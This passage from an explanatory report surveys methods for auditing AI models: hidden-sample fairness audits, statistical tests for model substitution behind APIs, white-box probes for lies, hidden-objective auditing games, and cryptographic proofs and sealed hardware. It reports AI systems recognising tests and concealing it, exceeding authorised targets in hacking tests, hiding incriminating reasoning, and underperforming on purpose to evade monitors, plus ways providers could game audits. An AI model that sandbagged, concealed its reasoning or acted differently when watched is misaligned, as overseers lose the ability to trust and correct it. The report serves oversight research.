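(*d* − *t* + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*s*)) × *S*.

Here *d* is the gap across the candidate set, *S* is the size of the smaller group in that set, and *s* is still the size of the smaller group in the sample. The square root is a safety margin. A random sample may look less fair than the full candidate set, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to make the full set look fairer than the rule requires.

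Suppose the auditor samples 400 questions from 2,000, with equal groups, and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing. The margin is √(2 ln(80)/200), or about 0.21. To hide the same 0.01 as before, the provider would have to alter about 220 answers instead of two. Those answers make up 11% of the candidate set, so 20 canaries would catch the tampering about 90% of the time.

This figure overstates the protocol's strength. The formula assumes that the tolerance is larger than the margin, which is 21 percentage points here, and a regulator is unlikely to accept a gap that large. With a smaller tolerance, the provider can at most remove the gap from the candidate set entirely, which takes fewer changes. A refinement in the paper's appendix reduces the margin in this example only to about 19 points.

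The theorem also does not give the fewest changes a provider might pass with. A provider willing to gamble could alter ten answers, which would bring the gap across all 2,000 questions down exactly to the tolerance and give it at best about an even chance of passing. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the larger candidate set does not by itself make the canaries more likely to catch the provider. The protocol helps because the provider has to either accept a serious risk of failing or alter a larger share of its answers to be safe.

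Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal records and hate speech. In each case the provider tries to hide half of its true gap. The table compares an ordinary audit, in which the provider knows the sample, with the hidden audit. The detection rates assume 20 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Questions in the audit | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
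|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 6,750 | 38 | 152 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Criminal records, by race | 1,389 | 39 | 156 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Hate speech, by language | 18,225 | 7 | 26 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Hiding the sample roughly doubled the chance of detection where that chance was low. Much of this increase follows from how the calculation was set up. In all seven comparisons in the paper, including the three shown here, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the calculation assumes the provider removes the whole gap from the candidate set. In the ordinary audit, the provider removes only half the gap and so alters half as large a share of the answers. The detection rates are also calculated, since nobody tried to cheat a working audit.

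The hate-speech result was poor in both audits because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidate set. Even with 50 canaries, the hidden audit would catch the provider less than 3% of the time. New York's audits would often have the same problem. In the city's example of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American women, and one altered answer would change their selection rate by about six percentage points. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly, which requires a candidate set with enough people from each.

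The cryptography adds little overhead. A million yes-or-no answers can be packed into 128 kilobytes, and with a table of that size each retrieval took about a millisecond and used eight kilobytes of data. With an eight-gigabyte table, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These timings exclude preparation. The provider also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, which in the example above means 2,000 questions for an audit of 400. That takes almost no computation for a model that scores loan applications, but it could take a lot for a large language model that writes long answers. The auditor sees no more of the model's answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which should make the protocol easier for companies to accept.

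The provider has to take part, so a regulator needs the legal power to compel it. The paper works out its guarantees for models that give yes-or-no decisions about two groups. It extends them to one other fairness measure and argues that they would carry over to more groups and more kinds of decision. Applying them to a chatbot's free-form replies would first require an agreed way to score those replies. A stronger method would run the model on encrypted questions, so that the provider never saw even the candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow for most uses today.

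The commitment also fixes only the table of answers and does not prove that the provider's commercial model produced them. A provider could generate every answer with a fairer model that no customer uses, and the auditor could detect the switch only through its canaries.

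## Checking that the model tested is the model customers use

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. A version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. But Meta had customised that version to appeal to voters, and the public could not download it.

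Meta had partly disclosed that the model ranked on LMArena was not the one it released. The ranked model had "Experimental" in its name, and Meta's launch announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" without explaining how it differed (Willison, 2025). LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that there was no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced.

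Users noticed the difference because they could try the released model themselves. It lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, tightened its policy and ranked the released version too. It came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

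Anyone could see this difference by reading a few answers. A provider that wanted to hide a substitution would choose a model with a similar style, and an auditor would then need statistics to detect the change.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest service gives different answers to the same question. Turning the randomness off does not make the answers match. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned it off for 100 prompts and found that commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the researchers' own copies of the same models. Small differences in hardware and software were the likely cause.

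Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing many answers at once. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a reference copy of the model it is supposed to run. A two-sample test then estimates whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It combines the average counts into a distance, a version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

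distance = agreement within the reference set + agreement within the service's set − 2 × agreement between the sets.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

Chance alone can produce a distance above zero. To allow for this, the auditor can mix the two sets, split them at random into two new ones, recalculate the distance and repeat this 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. An honest service would fail this test about one time in 20.

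Gao and colleagues tried the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The altered models included compressed ones, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing costs. In a separate experiment with 13 different models, the test distinguished every pair each time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

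In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

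### Which substitutions escape

Light compression is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version 77.8%. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, which checks how each answer from the service ranks among 100 answers from the reference copy. It detected 4-bit compression some of the time but mostly missed 8-bit compression. Missing light compression may not matter much to a regulator, because a model that gives nearly the same answers as the original will usually comply with a rule if the original does. But similar answers to ordinary questions don't prove the models behave alike in rare, dangerous cases.

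A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the two-sample test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest service.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did much better when the substitute was a different model. Its method calculates how improbable each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate changes, such as a different randomness setting, tend to make the whole batch more or less improbable, while a substitute produces a few unusually improbable answers. The method therefore corrects for the overall shift, counts the answers that are still highly improbable, and flags the service if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

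The table shows how often it detected a service that advertised the model Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with something else.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside service | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

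The last row matters to regulators because a provider could easily keep using an older version that lacks a required fix. Even when the older version answered a quarter of the requests, the method detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers.

The method also rarely flagged three services that ran 4-bit versions of the Qwen model, partly because the researchers deliberately counted some compressed versions as honest when they set the alarm threshold. When they adapted the tests of Gao and Zhu to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither test detected 10% substitution in short answers. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes it will tolerate before it chooses a test, since tolerating more changes can make real substitutions harder to detect.

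Some methods can also estimate how much traffic a provider diverts to another model, which could help a regulator set a penalty. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random output has a distinctive pattern. Among pairs of models with sufficiently different patterns, the method detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average. Given samples from the substitute model, it estimated the diverted share to within four percentage points. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also warn that a cheaper model can be trained to imitate another model's pattern and pass such tests.

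A service can pass an identity test and still give customers much worse answers than the model's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed an identity check, including two sold as GPT-5 whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why. An auditor who wants to know whether a medical chatbot is safe should therefore ask it medical questions through the same service customers use, even after confirming which model is running.

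### The missing reference copy

Gao, Zhu and Mei could test open models because they had the published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so a regulator has no independent copy to compare with the service.

To check a reseller, a tester can compare its model with the one served through the maker's own API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose repeatedly from short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compared how often each option came up. In trials with 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, 250 requests were usually enough to detect a complete substitution. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost less than five cents. The method relies on the maker's API being genuine, so it cannot show whether the maker is honest.

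To check that customers get the audited model, a regulator could require the provider to deposit a copy of it. The auditor would compare the copy's answers with answers bought through customer accounts. The comparison could reveal that the provider had deposited a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The deposit would have to include the hidden instructions, filters and settings as well as the weights, because all of them affect the answers. The provider would also have to renew the deposit after every significant update.

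A deposited copy of a leading model would be an obvious target for thieves. It could stay on a sealed machine at the provider's premises, since the auditor needs its answers but not its weights. Cryptographic commitments and hardware attestation might reduce the need for a deposit, but the provider would have to build them into its service.

An auditor can do part of this check without a deposit by comparing the answers it receives officially with answers it buys as a customer. If the provider gives the auditor special treatment, the two sets should differ. The auditor can also save its official answers and repeat the comparison months later, much as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes in an API over time. These comparisons would test whether the audit result applies to what customers receive, but they would not prove that the model matches the provider's documentation.

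### What a mismatch proves

Honest services often fail to match. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found differences in 14, which they traced to compression and low-level software. Several other innocent causes are common:

- **Updates.** The provider may have improved the model since the auditor collected the reference answers.
- **System prompts.** Mei and colleagues' method flagged a service that openly added its own hidden instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.
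- **Safety filters.** A filter that replaces some answers with refusals changes the overall pattern even if the model is the same.
- **Settings.** The Qwen developer's own service appeared to discourage repeated words. Before Mei and colleagues allowed for such settings, their method wrongly flagged it in 27% of audits with short answers.
- **Hardware and formatting.** Different chips and software can change a few words. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, Gao's test failed a service every time largely because it left out the space at the start of each answer.

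A mismatch shows that something differs but not why, as with Volkswagen's emissions on the road. On its own, it would justify demanding an explanation and records, but not imposing a fine.

Published version identifiers would make those explanations easier to check. Cai and colleagues call on providers to disclose exact model versions, including any compression. A regulator could require an identifier with every answer and a dated log of changes to the model, its system prompt and its filters. If the answers changed while the identifier stayed the same, the provider could not simply blame an update. The identifier would also have to show which product uses that version, since LMArena's users could not tell from the word "Experimental" that they were voting on a model Meta had not released. Because the identifiers come from the provider, the regulator would still have to compare them with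 actual answers.

Those answers should come from many ordinary accounts. Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest reseller could recognise likely test questions and send them to the genuine model, or choose the model according to a customer's service tier. Zhu and colleagues use everyday prompts and send each only once, to make them harder to recognise. But this does not help if the provider chooses the model by account. Suppose it permanently assigns 10% of customers to a cheaper model. An auditor with one account has a 90% chance of never encountering that model, however many questions it asks. With 30 randomly assigned accounts, the chance that at least one receives the cheaper model is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30).

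Testing 30 accounts separately also creates more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would fail on average even if the provider were honest, so the auditor should retest any account that fails or set a stricter threshold. It would be harder to open and pay for 30 accounts that the provider could not trace to the regulator.

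## How much access to a model's internals adds to an audit

The checks described so far rely mainly on a model's answers. A regulator could also ask for the model's weights and activations, its training data or the company's records. Each kind of access exposes more of the provider's secrets, so the regulator needs to know what it would add to the audit.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why auditors who see only outputs cannot do rigorous work. A model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter and tend to miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). They cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it. Their choice of questions can bias the result, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying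 flaw. Explanations worked out from outputs, including the model's own account of its reasoning, are often wrong. Engineers learn little from a bad answer about how to repair the model.

White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that produce a harmful answer instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, which shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

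Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters conservatives and liberals by agreeing with whichever it is talking to. Test questions can reveal examples, but finding none doesn't rule the behaviour out. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the chatbot is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

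Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace a problem to its source. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use a developer's internal test results to decide where to concentrate, and access to its code can save them weeks of work.

Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, rejected all five criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She does not have to guess at inputs because she uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, that engineers should find the cause, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She does not care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination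 tests.

O'Neil is right about the audits she describes. If records show that a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients worse, a regulator can act without knowing which part of the algorithm is responsible. But she asks whether a system already in use has harmed people, while Casper and colleagues also ask what a system could do in future. A company about to release a chatbot has no records of its use. Even a billion past conversations without a nerve-agent recipe would be weak evidence that no future user could get one with the right jailbreak. The reasons for a decision can also matter legally. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the EU may have a right to an explanation.

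O'Neil's method also requires more than a public interface. The company must provide the records, either voluntarily or because a regulator insists, and New York's hiring audits show how much an audit depends on which records a company provides. Evaluators of leading AI models often have much less access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that this access was often limited to the API and depended on the developer's discretion.

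### What more access bought in experiments

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how a simulated auditor's performance changes with its resources. The auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples whose correct answers the researchers know. They varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe first sees only the model's output. It then also gets the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and finally the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation inside it), starting with the one nearest the output.
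- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make, or of answers it can study.
- **Compute.** The researchers measured this by the size of the probe.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes 64 times at every combination of resources. If two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can trade some of one resource for more of another. The researchers call this an exchange rate.

**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions in 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals by only 1 to 3. The small gain from internals makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's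 outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone. The larger probe may have helped partly because the auditor was a neural network, since subtracting one group's rate from the other's takes almost no computation.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. For example, if the model rejects a loan applicant, the developer might return its response for a similar applicant it approved. The probe had to distinguish swapped responses from honest ones, using 1,500 small classifiers. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

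When the probe was given only the yes-or-no decision, it scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is still weak detection, but it includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing even with full access.

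The developer in this experiment deliberately chose substitutes about which the model was similarly confident. In an earlier version, the developer used the nearest case with the opposite decision. Those cases had raw scores close to zero, so an auditor who could see the raw score could detect the substitutions almost perfectly.

Access mattered so much here partly because the auditor had no other source of true answers. Canary queries, or the same questions asked through a customer's account, may reveal a model swap from outputs alone. Access to internals helps only if they belong to the model that customers use.

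**Lies.** The third task used transcripts from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether simple statements were true, and a separate instruction sometimes told the model to deceive the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores for the largest probe. In the last two columns, the probe uses the hidden layer nearest the output as well as the text and probabilities.

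| Model | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The amount of extra data needed to make up for not seeing one hidden layer differed greatly between models. For Mistral, 180 transcripts with the layer were as useful as 3,000 without it (0.884 against 0.883), or about 17 times as much data. For Gemma, 100 transcripts with the layer were about as useful as 3,000 without it. For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

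Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An auditor looking for lies of this kind would therefore need activations from just one layer, which is much less to request than the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that providers could run an auditor's analysis on their own servers without releasing the weights, but caution that some internal values might let someone reconstruct them.

The probes did much worse on types of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on but 0.67 on others. One of these other types was a false denial of knowing the answer to a question about weapons. Another was choosing the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question, which the probes for Llama and Mistral detected no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting other types, probably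 because they learned details specific to the first type. An inspector cannot know in advance how a model will lie, so the high scores in the table are a poor guide to how well a lie detector would work in a real audit.

The first two tasks are even further from real audits. Their classifiers take five numbers as input and have three small hidden layers. To detect swapped answers, the probe was also trained on about 1,050 other models whose responses were already labelled as honest or swapped, and a real auditor is unlikely to have such data. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what audits could do. The experiments also did not test access to weights, training data or company documents, so they do not show what most of Casper and colleagues' proposals would add.

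### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. Anthropic tested a more open-ended search in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data was enough to uncover the objective, while the team limited to the API failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it rests on a single API-only team and does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

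A larger experiment was less favourable to white-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They then trained the models further not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

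With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additions were all black-box tools, and the best of them raised the rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual conversation format. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker kind of training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

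The agent's skill may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's game. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful clues, but the agent ignored them, could not tell them from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. The agent also had no access to the training data. A regulator with white-box access therefore needs people or systems that can use it. For some faults, the regulator may do better to ask for the training data first.

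The best black-box tools also need the provider's cooperation. An ordinary chat window does not let users remove the conversation format or write the beginning of the model's reply, so a regulator may have to require the provider to offer these functions. Even with them, the tools lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing it.

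### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest provider's interface can mislead an auditor if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, as OpenAI's o3 did in Apollo Research's experiment.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

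These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, since the researchers asked them directly. They also do not show that a model would act on what it noticed. The question's wording mattered too. On two sets of work-like tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the conversation's motive, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from.

Developers report the same problem in their newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and did not always say so when it recognised one. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models had. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the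 model said it was being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) limits what the tests show. A regulator who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether Astra respected the limit, recognised the test, or did some of both.

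Reading a model's written reasoning can help an audit, but less than it used to. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

Several experiments cited by Li and colleagues found activation patterns linked to a model recognising that it was being tested, and changing those patterns altered its safety-related behaviour. An auditor with white-box access could run the same test with and without such a pattern and compare the results. An auditor with only API access cannot make this comparison by asking more questions, although more realistic questions may make the test harder to recognise.

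O'Neil's historical records largely avoid the problem because they come from ordinary use rather than a test. No such records exist before a release, so an auditor limited to the API then has little protection against a model that can recognise test questions.

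## Proofs and sealed hardware that let a provider show compliance without handing over the model

A provider that refuses to hand over its weights may still be willing to prove a claim about them, such as that the model it serves scored at least 90% on the regulator's secret test. Two technologies could support such a claim without exposing the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor sealed off from the machine's owner. It can run the regulator's test on the provider's model without either side seeing the other's files.

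### Proving a test score

The cryptographic route has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. It combines the weights with a random number and feeds them into a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same code.
2. The regulator sends its questions, and the provider runs the committed model on them. If the provider saw the questions first, it could train a model to pass and commit to that one.
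3. The provider produces a proof that it knows weights matching the published code, and that those weights answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.
4. The regulator runs a checking program on the code, the questions and the proof. It learns that the score is genuine but nothing else about the weights.

The provider has to read the questions to run them, so the test stops being secret at the second step. The regulator will need new questions for the next model.

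To build the proof, the provider breaks the model's calculation into small operations and records every intermediate value in a large grid. Equations link the values. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2, the provider enters all four numbers in the grid. They must satisfy 17 = 5 × 3 + 2, and the remainder must be smaller than 5. For operations that do not reduce easily to addition and multiplication, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

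Checking every equation would take longer than running the model, and would reveal the weights. The proof system therefore encodes the grid as polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*). Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the provider falsifies one value, polynomials that should match will differ almost everywhere, so a check at a point chosen at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose the change.

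*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended such audits to modern neural networks with a system called ZKAudit, which also covers training. The provider commits to its training data and proves that training on it produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request almost any calculation on the data or weights and receive the result with another proof.

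The models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. For the largest classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The cost of an audit depended on the question:

- Estimating where the recommender ranked a film, to see whether it was suppressing it, cost $0.42 for a result accurate to within five percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within one point.
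- Comparing 1,020 training photographs with a copyright holder's image cost $108.
- Training the recommender twice, to measure the effect of changing its inputs, cost $8,456.

The October 2025 framework *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* applies the method to a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model and approved inputs. The bank commits to both, then proves that the score the auditor asks about came from them. A proof took 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and 7.8 seconds for an image classifier with 3.5 million. For the smaller model, that was more than 100,000 times as long as calculating the answer. A bank could easily produce a proof for one disputed loan, but probably not for every decision it makes.

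### Proofs for large language models

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. Seven months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

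Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developers tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick's output. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

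*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai that proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
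| Computing time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems ran on different chips, and their proving times were compared with different ways of serving the model, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

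FlashProve is already fast enough for a regulator's test. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling the 1,024-token limit, one H100 chip could prove the answers in about 2.6 hours, and a 24-thread processor could check the proofs in under five hours. Only one token per question needs proving if the model answers immediately with a letter. The regulator would count the correct answers itself.

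Written answers are harder to verify. FlashProve has an option that covers every token of a reply, but Solberg notes that it accepts words the model did not rank first, does not check how the service chose among likely words, and cannot distinguish a shortened reply from a complete one. Sable has none of these weaknesses, and a proof for a 4,096-token reply costs 6.4 cents. However, about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable in its current form for models whose weights are already public.

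Both systems prove the output of a modified model, one converted to whole numbers. The conversion is needed because a proof requires exact arithmetic. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's converted model and the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Two of the models that Sable converted scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test, but even a difference that small could decide whether a model meets a 90% pass mark.

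In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that an honest provider may be unable to prove a reply if its ordinary service and the whole-number version disagree. Song's alternative leaves the service unchanged, records the service's calculations and proves a random selection of them to within a permitted rounding error. By default, this method guarantees detection only if at least half of the calculation or of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

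The default suits a customer who suspects that a provider has switched to a cheaper model, because the switch would make nearly every calculation wrong. It suits a safety test less well, because changing a few words can turn a dangerous answer into a harmless one. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the system's guarantee.

Random checks can also be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an older system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The new method commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals selected parts of it. Those parts include some of the model's weights, so a provider that wants to keep its model secret would have to limit how often anyone checks.

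Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested them on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, where one challenge of 512 tokens took 131 seconds to prove. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens.

Companies have begun to sell proofs of this kind. The startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and says its system is currently limited to 16,000 tokens.

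### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment can keep the regulator's questions secret from the provider even while the model answers them. It relies on hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip saying which code and data it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this in three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the sealed environment, the environment first compresses it. It then signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
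2. The provider and the auditor each check a signed statement about the software in the environment. They encrypt their files so that only the environment can read them, and upload them. The environment runs the test and publishes one overall score in a public log, with a signed statement linking it to the model and the test.
3. When customers use the model, another sealed environment loads it only if its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's prompt, the model and the audit score.

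In the 90% example, the second step would confirm the score, and the third would confirm that customers receive the model that was tested. The regulator could also reuse its questions, since the provider never sees them.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the signed statement identifies the exact weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the result comes from an approved version of the test.
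- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the test data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the environment's software and the hashes of the model and test are public, so outsiders can rebuild the software and inspect it.
- **Statelessness:** every session starts with empty memory, so one user's prompt cannot leak to the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a customer can confirm which model produced an answer.

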